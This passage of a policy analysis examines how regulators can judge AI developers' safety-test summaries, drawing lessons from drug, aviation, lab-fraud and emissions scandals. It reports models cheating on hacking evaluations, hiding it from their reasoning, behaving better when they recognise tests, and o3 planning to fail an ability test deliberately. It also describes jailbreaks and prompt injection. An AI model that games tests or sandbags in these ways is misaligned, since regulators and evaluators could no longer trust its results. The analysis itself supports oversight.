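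Le Noury and colleagues conclude that an analysis of harms requires these forms, but their figures support a weaker claim. The company's list missed 14% of side effects for paroxetine and 13% for the placebo, so the omissions barely changed the comparison between them. The count of 11 suicidal patients came from the company's study report and its appendices, which showed doctors' original descriptions beside the company's labels. Those descriptions seem to have been more useful than the forms. However, the team read only a third of the forms, and at least 1,000 pages were missing from those.

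The reanalysis could also have been biased, because one of its authors had testified against GSK in lawsuits over paroxetine and another had advised lawyers suing the company. The researchers coded the side effects without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and acknowledged that others might classify three of the suicidal patients differently. Even if all three had been on paroxetine and were no longer counted as suicidal, at least eight suicidal patients would remain in the paroxetine group, compared with two on the placebo.

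The FDA never approved paroxetine for adolescents, so the article mainly misled doctors, who could still prescribe it to them. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included promoting the drug for this age group (Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). GSK has maintained that the article reflected its authors' honest views. The journal attached a warning to the article in September 2025, 24 years after publication, and a judge has since dismissed a lawsuit seeking its retraction (Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*).

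An engineering file for Boeing's 737 MAX had a similar problem. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The version that Boeing first described to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worked only at high speed and moved the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, using readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

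The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change. Key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training said they didn't. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department worth more than $2.5 billion, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the training officials about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of those pilots in 2022.

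The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft described a more alarming omission. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the tail moved without a command, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing didn't share this with the FAA. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds, in line with FAA guidance.

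The simulator record is raw data that could have changed the FAA's decision if the agency had known to ask for it. The enlarged MCAS was a different problem, because the description had once been roughly accurate but was now out of date. Some FAA employees already knew the new figures. A rule requiring Boeing to send every important change to each official relying on the old description would probably have helped more than a large amount of flight data.

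### Invented results

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, was one of the largest American toxicology laboratories in the 1970s. Chemical and drug companies sent its reports to regulators to show that their products were safe. In 1976 an FDA pathologist, Adrian Gross, became suspicious of one of its rat studies, and inspectors went to examine the laboratory's records.

Investigators found that staff at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) had invented results and replaced dead animals without recording it. The lab's notes listed some rats as dead, then listed the same rats as alive in later entries. American and Canadian officials then audited hundreds of IBT's studies and rejected more than 70% of them. In 1983 a jury convicted three former IBT officials of fraud.

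No one could have discovered this fraud from a well-written summary. IBT was caught because nobody had altered the laboratory's notebooks to match its reports. If the notebooks had been faked too, an agency that received only copies would have been fooled. Catching that kind of fraud requires visiting the laboratory or having someone repeat the experiment.

The FDA responded by issuing rules on good laboratory practice in 1978, and other regulators adopted similar ones. A laboratory must write a plan before each study, name one person responsible for it, and keep the raw data and specimens. Staff who didn't work on the study must check it, and inspectors may examine everything. Regulators can usually read a summary with some confidence because the records behind it exist and inspectors might check them. But a laboratory could follow all the rules and still produce a poor study, for example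 by testing a chemical on far too few rats.

### Genuine results from a rigged test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their official American emissions tests, and the measurements were correct. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them around California. Their results, published in 2014, showed that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

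Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars, but California's regulators tested them again and found that the repair had done little. The regulators refused to approve the company's next models, and in September 2015 it admitted that its software ran the full emissions controls only during official tests. The software recognised a test from signs such as speed and the position of the steering wheel. The Environmental Protection Agency's first notice covered nearly half a million cars in the United States.

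This case came closest to fabrication, although every number was real. Officials could have demanded every second of laboratory data and checked it for years, and they would only have become more confident that the cars were clean. Inspecting the engine software might have exposed the trick, if the inspectors had known what to look for. The researchers exposed it by testing only three cars in conditions that the manufacturer didn't control.

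### What full review costs, and what it adds

The strongest evidence that regulators don't need to review all the raw data is that Europe has managed without doing so. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) judges drugs mainly from companies' summaries and study reports, in a format that makes reanalysis difficult, according to *EMA Evaluates Access to Raw Data from Clinical Trials*. Rueckbeil (2024) explains in *Clinical trials raw data pilot* that the EMA's medicines committee can ask for the raw data but doesn't receive it by default.

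The FDA and the European Medicines Agency seldom disagree, which suggests that the FDA's practice of rerunning the analysis doesn't often change the answer. Kashoki and colleagues (2020) compared the agencies' decisions on 107 new-drug applications from 2014 to 2016 and found the same final decision in 98% of cases. The comparison is imperfect because companies generally send both agencies the same trials and know that the FDA will check the numbers, so Europe may be benefiting from American checking. Still, the high rate of agreement suggests that an agency can judge drugs without the raw data.

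EMA has been trying out the American approach since September 2022. Its *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* covers the first five applications for which companies volunteered their raw data. In a survey, 83% of respondents saw a benefit for the assessment, such as a better understanding of the product or fewer questions for the company, and 93% saw a benefit for choosing which trial sites to inspect.

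These figures measure enthusiasm more than results. EMA's *Clinical study data pilot* (2024) reports 60 participants, including EMA staff who were coordinating the work, and a response rate of just over 60%. The survey doesn't show whether the data reversed any decision. Participants thought detailed analysis was most valuable for complicated applications and for drugs whose benefits and risks were closely balanced, so EMA suggested simple standard analyses for every application and deeper ones for a selected few.

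The pilot also found that European agencies were short of people with the right skills, particularly statistical programmers. The agencies will need these people because a new EU law will require electronic trial data with most initial applications to EMA, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026). The pilot will run until the end of 2026, and in April the agencies had not yet decided how to allocate resources for the work.

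American companies pay for much of the FDA's review work through fees, and the agency charges more than $4 million to review a new drug application with clinical data. A standard review takes most of a year. That delay is acceptable when the drug isn't on sale yet, but an agency responding to a public jailbreak of an AI system has a few days to decide.

The format of the data can matter as much as the amount. At the speed of the Study 329 team, one person would need about 3,000 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work, to read the forms of all 275 patients. The team spent much of its time struggling with the remote desktop. With the same information in a searchable file, it could have found every mention of suicide in minutes and spent its time on the difficult cases.

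Spot checks are cheaper still, but they deter cheating only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a dishonest summary saves a company €1 million, and any check would reveal the dishonesty. If the agency checks 5% of summaries, the penalty must exceed €20 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. If it checks 20%, the threshold falls to €5 million. Inspectors also need to choose the cases themselves and arrive with little warning, because a company that knows which file they will open can put just that file in order.

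### When to insist on the raw results

Officials should first ask for a plan and a complete list of tests, because these take little work to provide and would have exposed the largest faults in the antidepressant trials. If Alder's developer had recorded its 100 virology questions and its scoring rule before testing, Commerce could see at once whether the summary reported the result the developer had promised. Without a plan, the developer could have run five tests and described only the most reassuring one, so officials would have a much better reason to ask for everything.

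Raw results matter most when somebody had to interpret each case. There is much more room to dispute whether a teenager was suicidal or "emotionally labile", or whether Alder failed to answer a question or refused to, than to dispute an instrument's measurement of nitrogen oxides. In Study 329, six patients made the difference between a modest worry and an obvious danger. An agency that relies on a count of interpreted cases should read at least a sample of the original material, and all the serious cases when there are only a few.

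Whether a summary is enough also depends on the size of the margin. If Alder had answered 2 questions out of 100 with its filters off, a few grading errors wouldn't change whether it counted as dangerous, and Commerce could reasonably accept the summary after a spot check. At 38, just below the virologists' 40, the same few errors could change the decision. This fits what EMA's pilot participants reported about closely balanced drugs.

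An agency can also accept an unfavorable summary with less checking than a favorable one. A company has little reason to invent dangers in its own product, so Commerce could act on a summary in which the developer admitted that Alder's filters had failed. Checking a favorable summary matters most when the decision is hard to undo, such as allowing the developer to publish the weights. This rule is less reliable for AI than for drugs, because a developer can advertise its model by describing it as frighteningly capable.

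### Where AI models differ from drugs and cars

The biggest difference between AI and drugs, and one that helps the regulator, is that AI tests are easy to repeat. Nobody could repeat Study 329 to settle a dispute, since that would mean enrolling another 275 depressed adolescents in a trial of a drug that may make them suicidal. An agency with access to Alder could ask it the same 100 questions again today, along with 100 new ones. For AI, new tests can therefore replace some of the raw data that drug regulators have to collect. They also catch invented results, which a file of transcripts might not.

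ECHA has to sample from tens of thousands of registrations, but only a handful of developers would count as very large under the FRONTIER Act. So an agency could look closely at each one and sample only to choose which transcripts to read.

Two other differences make AI models harder to assess than drugs. A developer can change a model's training, filters or instructions several times between the test and the decision, whereas paroxetine is the same molecule in every trial. Even a perfect set of raw results might describe a version that nobody uses any more, much as Boeing's file described a version of MCAS that no longer existed. Drug regulators also share a standard dictionary for classifying side effects, which allowed the Study 329 team to show that "emotional lability" was a strange label. AI testers have no dictionary that is as widely accepted, so two honest developers may classify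 identical transcripts differently.

The Volkswagen case probably resembles AI most closely. Volkswagen engineers wrote the software that recognised the test, so somebody could confess and investigators could find the code. A model, however, might learn during training to behave differently when tested, without anyone intending it, and there may be no readable code to find. More transcripts from the same test wouldn't help much, just as more laboratory data wouldn't have helped with the Jetta.

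Officials dealt with the cars by measuring their emissions in ordinary use, but this approach only partly works for AI. They can directly measure the pollution that worries them from a diesel on a motorway, at almost no risk to anyone, but they can't wait for a customer to grow a virus with Alder's help and then record how useful it was. They can instead disguise their tests as ordinary requests and compare the answers with those from the official evaluation. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the official score, however complete the records behind it.

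## Reading an AI test result as evidence

An AI test can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more convincingly than it can show that the model lacks one. If Alder correctly explains why a virus culture keeps dying, it has shown that it can, even if it fails on later attempts. A wrong answer may mean that Alder lacks the ability, or that the testers phrased the question badly, stopped too early or left out a tool it needed.

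The more likely a test was to detect a dangerous ability, the more an official should be reassured when it finds nothing. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that Alder can explain how to spread a virus through the air. If a thorough test that would detect this ability 90% of the time finds nothing, the official's estimate should fall to about 9% (0.05 ÷ 0.55). If a hasty test that would detect it only 30% of the time finds nothing, the estimate should fall only to about 41% (0.35 ÷ 0.85). A developer could truthfully report "no evidence" of the ability after either test.

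These percentages are illustrations, because nobody knows the detection rate of a real test. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests in general were not yet good enough to rule out a harmful ability.

A success is stronger evidence, provided that the model didn't cheat. The UK AI Security Institute tested several models on hacking tasks, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every one sometimes tried to break the rules. Some searched the internet for the solution, and others attacked systems that weren't the target. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate of attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. Many of the models' attempts presumably failed. But the models often left the cheating out of their written reasoning and didn't reliably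 admit it when asked, so a tester has to check what a model did before counting a success.

### What a percentage allows

Suppose testers ask Alder for help with one laboratory step 100 times, and it fails every time. Its true success rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), because a model with that rate would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.97^100). To lower the limit to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row. At a 3% success rate, 50 independent attempts would include at least one success about 78% of the time.

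This calculation assumes that the 100 attempts are a fair sample of the attempts that worry officials. If testers ask ten questions ten times each, they learn a lot about how the system answers those ten and much less about how it answers others. ExecutiveGov describes guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI, on statistical models that can estimate this uncertainty more precisely than a plain average does.

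Small failure rates also add up when a safeguard faces many attacks. If a filter blocks 99% of attempts, at least one of 300 independent attempts will get through about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300).

But real attempts aren't independent, and this can make the filter look better or worse than it is. A filter might always block 99 wordings of a request and never block the hundredth. Someone who sends the same blocked wording 300 times will fail every time, while someone who finds the hundredth will always succeed and can post it on a forum. Attackers also learn from each failure, though a developer may close an account after the first few suspicious requests.

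CAISI saw how adapting attacks to a model can change a test result when it tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. It hid instructions in emails and documents to see whether they could hijack the model while it worked as an agent. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the 31 publicly known attacks worked, so a summary that covered only those attacks could have reported a success rate of zero. CAISI then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this than other downloadable models, but fewer than the American models in the comparison.

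The same arithmetic makes a small reporting error matter. When Anthropic announced the end of the June order, it said its new filter blocked the technique in the Amazon report in "over 99% of cases". CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gave the figure as "99.9%". "Over 99%" could mean 99.9%, but it could also mean 99.1%. If the filter blocked 99% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts would be about 95%. If it blocked 99.9%, the chance would be about 26%. Anthropic was also describing only one technique, so officials can't infer from either figure how well the filter would block a new one.

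### Time, tools and tries

The effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities, called elicitation, can affect the score more than the choice of model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, which tests frontier models, in which different elicitation methods changed the results of some agent tasks much more than switching between versions of a model did. The paper concludes that a claim about ability that doesn't describe the elicitation is a claim about one test set-up.

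In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured one part of this effort, the computing a model may use during a task. They gave models far larger budgets than most published tests allow, counted in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On a set of hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised the average score by about 12 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens had about the same effect.

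The extra budget barely helped on two software benchmarks, where testers already allow a lot of computing, or on medical questions. So an official can't correct every low score by adding 12 points. The hacking results are more worrying for a regulator, because all ten models that AISI had run on 71 hacking tasks were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Their scores are therefore minimums, and the test doesn't show where they would have levelled off.

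McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually achieve more with a large budget. A developer that keeps the same small budget each year so that its scores are comparable may therefore understate each new model's abilities by more than the last.

The number of tries had a large effect too, especially when the model could find out whether it had been right. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit new answers raised its score by about 25 points if it was told after each one whether the answer was correct, and by about 9 points if it wasn't. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because a hacker knows within seconds whether an attack worked. It is less realistic for virology, because someone growing a virus may wait days to learn that Alder's advice was wrong, and each attempt uses up materials. A hacking test that allows only one try therefore probably understates the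 danger, while a virology test with instant feedback may overstate it.

A developer should explain why the effort it puts into testing a model matches the effort it expects from attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's safety framework 50% on this point. The company had listed sensible methods, such as further training and the use of tools, but hadn't linked them to what real attackers would do. AISI's team suggests publishing the whole curve of test scores against computing power, which shows what almost anybody could get from the model at the low end and what a well-funded group could get at the high end.

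### What counts as a success

In 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, the same as its older o1 model. OpenAI asked the models to choose the single correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran it in a harder format that required models to pick every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). The easier format probably hid the improvement because both models were already close to the highest score it could measure.

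OpenAI had disclosed which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report came out, so this wasn't concealment. But an official who relied on the report would have thought that virology skills had not changed between the two models.

The rules on cheating can change a result even more. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take. The answer depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated:

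| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. That judgment may well be right, but the outside tester relied on the developer for evidence when its own test didn't produce a reliable result.

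Counting how often a model complies with harmful requests can overestimate the help an attacker would get. When CAISI used public jailbreaks to ask GLM-5.2 for help with cyberattacks, the answers often became less detailed. Somebody has to read the answers and judge whether they would be useful to an attacker.

### Compared with which people

Alder's score of 60 sounds worrying mainly because virologists averaged 40. Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models on six chemistry and biology tests, but not with people. When Reed and colleagues compared the model's scores with those of human experts, it beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

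They acknowledge that, in their own comparison, the experts answered a harder format of the virology test than Gemini did, so Gemini's lead on that test may be exaggerated. An official looking at Alder's 20-point lead should ask whether the virologists had the same questions, as much time as they needed, and access to the internet. Forty per cent might be a poor score for a specialist with a day to look things up.

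Even a fair comparison measures only how well a model answers questions, while the laws mostly concern what people could do with its help. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading AI safety tests as scientists read papers, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. To support a claim that a model helps people do something, testers need an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it.

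The United States does not yet have a settled official method for these studies. NIST opened a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment on November 24, 2026, with a deadline of February 22. "SI" in the title stands for super intelligence.

### Which version of the model

AISI received two successive versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview while the company was developing it. The newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. A report on the older version would have been accurate about that version but would have understated what the newer one could do.

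The safeguards that were on during a test matter just as much. CAISI compared GLM-5.2's abilities with those of American models with their outer filters off, then tested safeguards on American models with the filters on. Someone could easily quote a hacking score from the first test in a press release about the public product without mentioning that the filters were off. AISI gives a similar warning about one of its own hacking tests, which it ran with internet access on and the developers' filters off.

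Details of the set-up can also shift a score. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5–10% lower when it didn't use the prompt from the developer, Z.ai. CAISI also tested a compressed version of the model, because Z.ai seemed to offer that version to its own customers. To check its set-up, CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results, an easy precaution that any agency could copy.

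### When a model detects a test

A model may behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers have found this in real models by changing what the models think about. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises one study, by Schoen and colleagues, in which models took fewer hidden, forbidden actions when their reasoning mentioned an evaluation. In another, by Aranguri and Bloom, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused more harmful requests when it mentioned an evaluation.

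In a related experiment, described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Anthropic researchers suppressed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features, including one associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being in a test much less often and misbehaved more. Part of its good behaviour in the original test therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test.

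Officials can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a few points from a score. The evidence that it changes behaviour is mixed, and in one 2025 study cited by *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the effect differed in size and direction between models. A model that classifies a harmful request as a test might refuse it to look safe, or comply because nothing is at stake. The problem also seems greater for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability, since one benchmark found models more sensitive to safety evaluations than to capability evaluations. However, a model can also fail an ability test on purpose, as o3 planned to do in one transcript.

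If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, that is poor evidence that the model hasn't noticed it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write code in a particular style more often when a task looked like a test. They then removed every mention of testing they could detect in the models' reasoning. One model still used the style 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller one 65 points more often. The researchers trained this habit into the models deliberately, so the figures don't show how common it is in commercial models. Asking a model afterwards whether it noticed the test is also unreliable, because it may recognise the test only when someone raises the subject.

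METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating mildly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. An agency that sees a safety score suddenly improve should therefore ask what caused the change before treating it as good news.

### What developers leave out

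The most detailed audit of developers' test reports covers three from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed and colleagues compared the chemical and biological tests in each report with the STREAM checklist, which McCaslin helped write. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each met at least partly by one or more reports. But when each report was judged on its best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

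Every report failed the same seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a specific result that would have disproved the developer's conclusion. Without an example question, it is hard to know whether "bioweapons knowledge" means recalling a fact or planning an experiment. Readers also need the elicitation details to tell whether a test was thorough or hasty.

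The developers wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so newer reports may be better. But the audit covered three of the most open companies, and some others had published hardly anything to audit.

METR found a different kind of weakness in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Most of the company's tests of independent work had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. They answered whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, and the lowest probability they could choose was "under 50%".

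METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that such an answer could mean anything from 0% to 50%. Five employees had at first given more worrying answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, but didn't follow up in the same way with employees who had given reassuring answers. It then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

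Anthropic reported the five changed answers in its published system card, its main report on the model, but the missing answer came out only in the company's correspondence with METR. In its original review, METR (2026) classed the miscount as a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a field of research. So a summary can be right even if its evidence is inadequate. But an agency may most need to decide before a model is released, when there is no evidence from public use.

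In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's unredacted report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work. METR found the evidence generally clear but objected to the strength of the reasoning in several places. An official who checks only whether the numbers are correct would miss weak reasoning.

### When outside testers get a different result

CAISI and the Chinese company DeepSeek disagreed in spring 2026 about how close DeepSeek's V4 Pro model was to the best American models. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as models released roughly two months earlier. CAISI used its own set of tests and placed the model about eight months behind.

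CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, so DeepSeek doesn't appear to have fabricated its results. The two sides differed mainly in their choice of tests. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's model scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and Opus scored 60%.

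CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which has an interest in American models looking good, and outsiders can't inspect the private test. But CAISI finalized its list of tests before seeing the results, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. Its private questions are also less likely than public ones to have leaked into the model's training data.

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model was significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private programming test. For a regulator, that exaggeration matters less than the fact that Z.ai had published nothing on the model's hacking ability or safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable at hacking of any downloadable model at its release. It refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building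 working attacks.

Developers' published scores can often be reproduced. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared companies' scores on the GPQA science questions with its own results for models from 2023 to 2025, and most matched closely. Because GPQA is a standard public test, a false score would be easy to catch, so this match is only weak evidence about private biology tests. Still, the comparison and the DeepSeek case together suggest that an official should usually spend less time checking for invented numbers and more time looking for missing tests. Drug regulators had a similar experience with antidepressants.

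Outside testing has limits too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators often get restricted access to the model and little information or time. It proposes three levels of access, from asking the model questions up to examining its internal workings, so that evaluators can state briefly what access they had. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about outside evaluators' independence as Anthropic and OpenAI use them more.

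The contracts give some grounds for these doubts. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol and could have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. Anthropic could have vetoed the review of its risk report. METR says OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions and Anthropic removed nothing, but it also warned the public not to treat the OpenAI evaluation as formal oversight. If companies can veto reviews, the published ones may be more favourable than the full set.

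A simple partial remedy is for reviewers to state what the company removed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that the redactions contained nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

Some reports get no outside review. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust that helps govern Anthropic could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

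### Questions for an official who has only a summary

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) offers a useful way to grade evidence of this kind. It allows cautious use of a somewhat artificial test with reasonable elicitation. It rejects results that rest on a single model in a single scenario, on hand-picked prompts, or on a test that the model probably recognised. An official could adapt this approach to a developer's summary:

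| Ask | If the summary doesn't answer |
|---|---|
| Which version did you test, with which safeguards, and how hard did you try to bring out the ability? | Stop relying on any claim that the model lacks it |
| Was the score still rising when you stopped? | Treat the score as a minimum |
| How many questions, attempts and successes were there? | Ignore the percentage until you have the counts |
| What counted as a success, and who read the transcripts to check for cheating and refusals? | Don't treat a pass as proof of ability or a fail as proof of its absence |
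| Which people did you compare the model with, and under what conditions? | Don't accept words such as "low" or "limited" |
| How did you check whether the model had recognised the test? | Give less weight to good behaviour |
| Which other tests did you run, and what result would have changed your conclusion? | Assume that you are seeing the favourable tests |
| Who outside the company saw the evidence, and could the company block their report? | Treat the conclusion as the developer's own |

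An official should not go past the first row until it is answered, because every other answer depends on it. A developer could supply 10,000 carefully graded transcripts, but if they came from last year's model, or from testers who gave the model one try and no tools, they would rule out little about the model on sale. The developer already has this information and can provide it in an afternoon without revealing anything dangerous.

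An official who rejects a summary keeps the estimate of danger they had before reading it, rather than raising it. For Alder's advice on spreading a virus through the air, that estimate was 50%.

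## Deciding how sure to be, and defending the decision

If an official believes there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous, the law's standard of proof determines whether that is enough to act on. A court may later check the decision under its own standard of review.

### Four standards on one scale

| Standard | What it means | Rough probability | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that an official can point to, more than a hunch | 20–30% | Briefly stopping someone in the street |
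| Substantial evidence | Evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate | No fixed figure, and possibly under 50% | A court checking an agency's findings |
| More likely than not | The fact is more probable than its opposite | Over 50% | Most civil lawsuits |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The fact is highly probable | About 75% | Committing someone to a psychiatric hospital |

Only "more likely than not" has a number built into it. The other percentages are rules of thumb, and judges generally avoid giving figures.

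Substantial evidence is hard to place on this scale because courts mostly use it to check somebody else's finding. Judge Garcia explained in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) that a court upholds a finding supported by substantial evidence even if the judges might have decided differently. The Pentagon had put DJI, a Chinese drone maker, on a list of "Chinese military companies", partly because it believed that DJI was receiving help from the Chinese state. Its evidence for this was a news article reporting that DJI was one of 1,636 officially recognised technology centres and that these centres receive subsidies and tax breaks. DJI's lawyers said it had never received any help this way, but the court accepted the Pentagon's inference. A judge who thought there was only a 35% chance that DJI had received this help could still have upheld the finding.

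### What "adequate evidence" might mean

The U.S. House bill requires the Secretary to show "adequate evidence" at a hearing but doesn't define the term. Federal contracting rules define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief that a particular act or omission has occurred. Under those rules, an agency needs adequate evidence to suspend a contractor while it investigates. To debar the contractor, usually for up to three years, it must show that the disputed facts are more likely true than not. In *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), the D.C. Circuit compared adequate evidence to the probable cause that police need for an arrest, which is more than an uncorroborated accusation but less than the evidence required at trial.

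If courts borrowed this meaning, the standard would fall between reasonable suspicion and more likely than not. Alder, which the agency's scientists thought 40% likely to meet the danger threshold, would probably stay suspended. The comparison is reasonable because a provisional order, like a contractor's suspension, is meant to be temporary. But a suspended contractor loses only government business, while a suspended model can lose all its customers. The contracting definition also concerns past events, whereas the Secretary would be predicting a disaster.

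A developer could argue for a higher standard by citing *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), in which the Supreme Court held that agencies must normally meet the more-likely-than-not standard in formal hearings. That argument is weak because the rule doesn't apply when Congress chooses another standard, and section 8 doesn't clearly require a formal hearing.

The standard of proof for the final order is harder to determine, because the order requires a full "finding" of imminent catastrophic risk but has no stated standard. Since the provisional order needs only a "preliminary determination", the finding presumably needs something stronger, and "more likely than not" is the obvious candidate. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence that states the standard.

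If Congress doesn't define "adequate evidence", a judge will. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old practice of accepting agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous laws. Judges must now interpret statutes themselves, though Congress can still give an agency the job of defining a term. The FRONTIER Act's list of required regulations doesn't include one on section 8, so a court might ignore a Secretary's announcement that any credible report counts as adequate evidence. *Loper Bright* left in place courts' deference to agencies on questions of fact, such as what a model can do.

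### When an order is worth its cost

Legal standards of proof don't directly depend on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose a company sells a model called Hazel, and officials fear that criminals will use it to destroy $50 billion of other companies' data and equipment. Suspending Hazel would prevent this but cost its developer and customers $2 billion. The expected savings exceed that cost if the chance of the disaster is above 4% (2 ÷ 50).

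Officials first estimate a 2% chance that Hazel is dangerous, so they should not designate it. They then run a test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and it flags Hazel. Out of 1,000 models like Hazel, 20 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 16 of them. It would also flag 98 of the 980 safe ones. So 16 of the 114 flagged models, or about 14%, would be dangerous.

With a 14% chance that Hazel is dangerous, the suspension order prevents an expected loss of about $7 billion at a cost of $2 billion, so the agency should act. But the order would clearly fail a more-likely-than-not test, and probably an adequate-evidence test too. Requiring a 50% chance of danger would make financial sense only if suspending Hazel cost $25 billion.

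More testing can close the gap, provided that each new test makes its mistakes independently of the others:

| Positive tests | Chance that Hazel is dangerous | Expected loss prevented | Highest of the standards of proof met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $1 billion | None |
| One | 14% | $7 billion | Reasonable suspicion, at most |
| Two | 57% | $28 billion | More likely than not |
| Three | 91% | $46 billion | Clear and convincing |

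Running the same questions again wouldn't count as an independent test, because any flaw in them would mislead officials twice.

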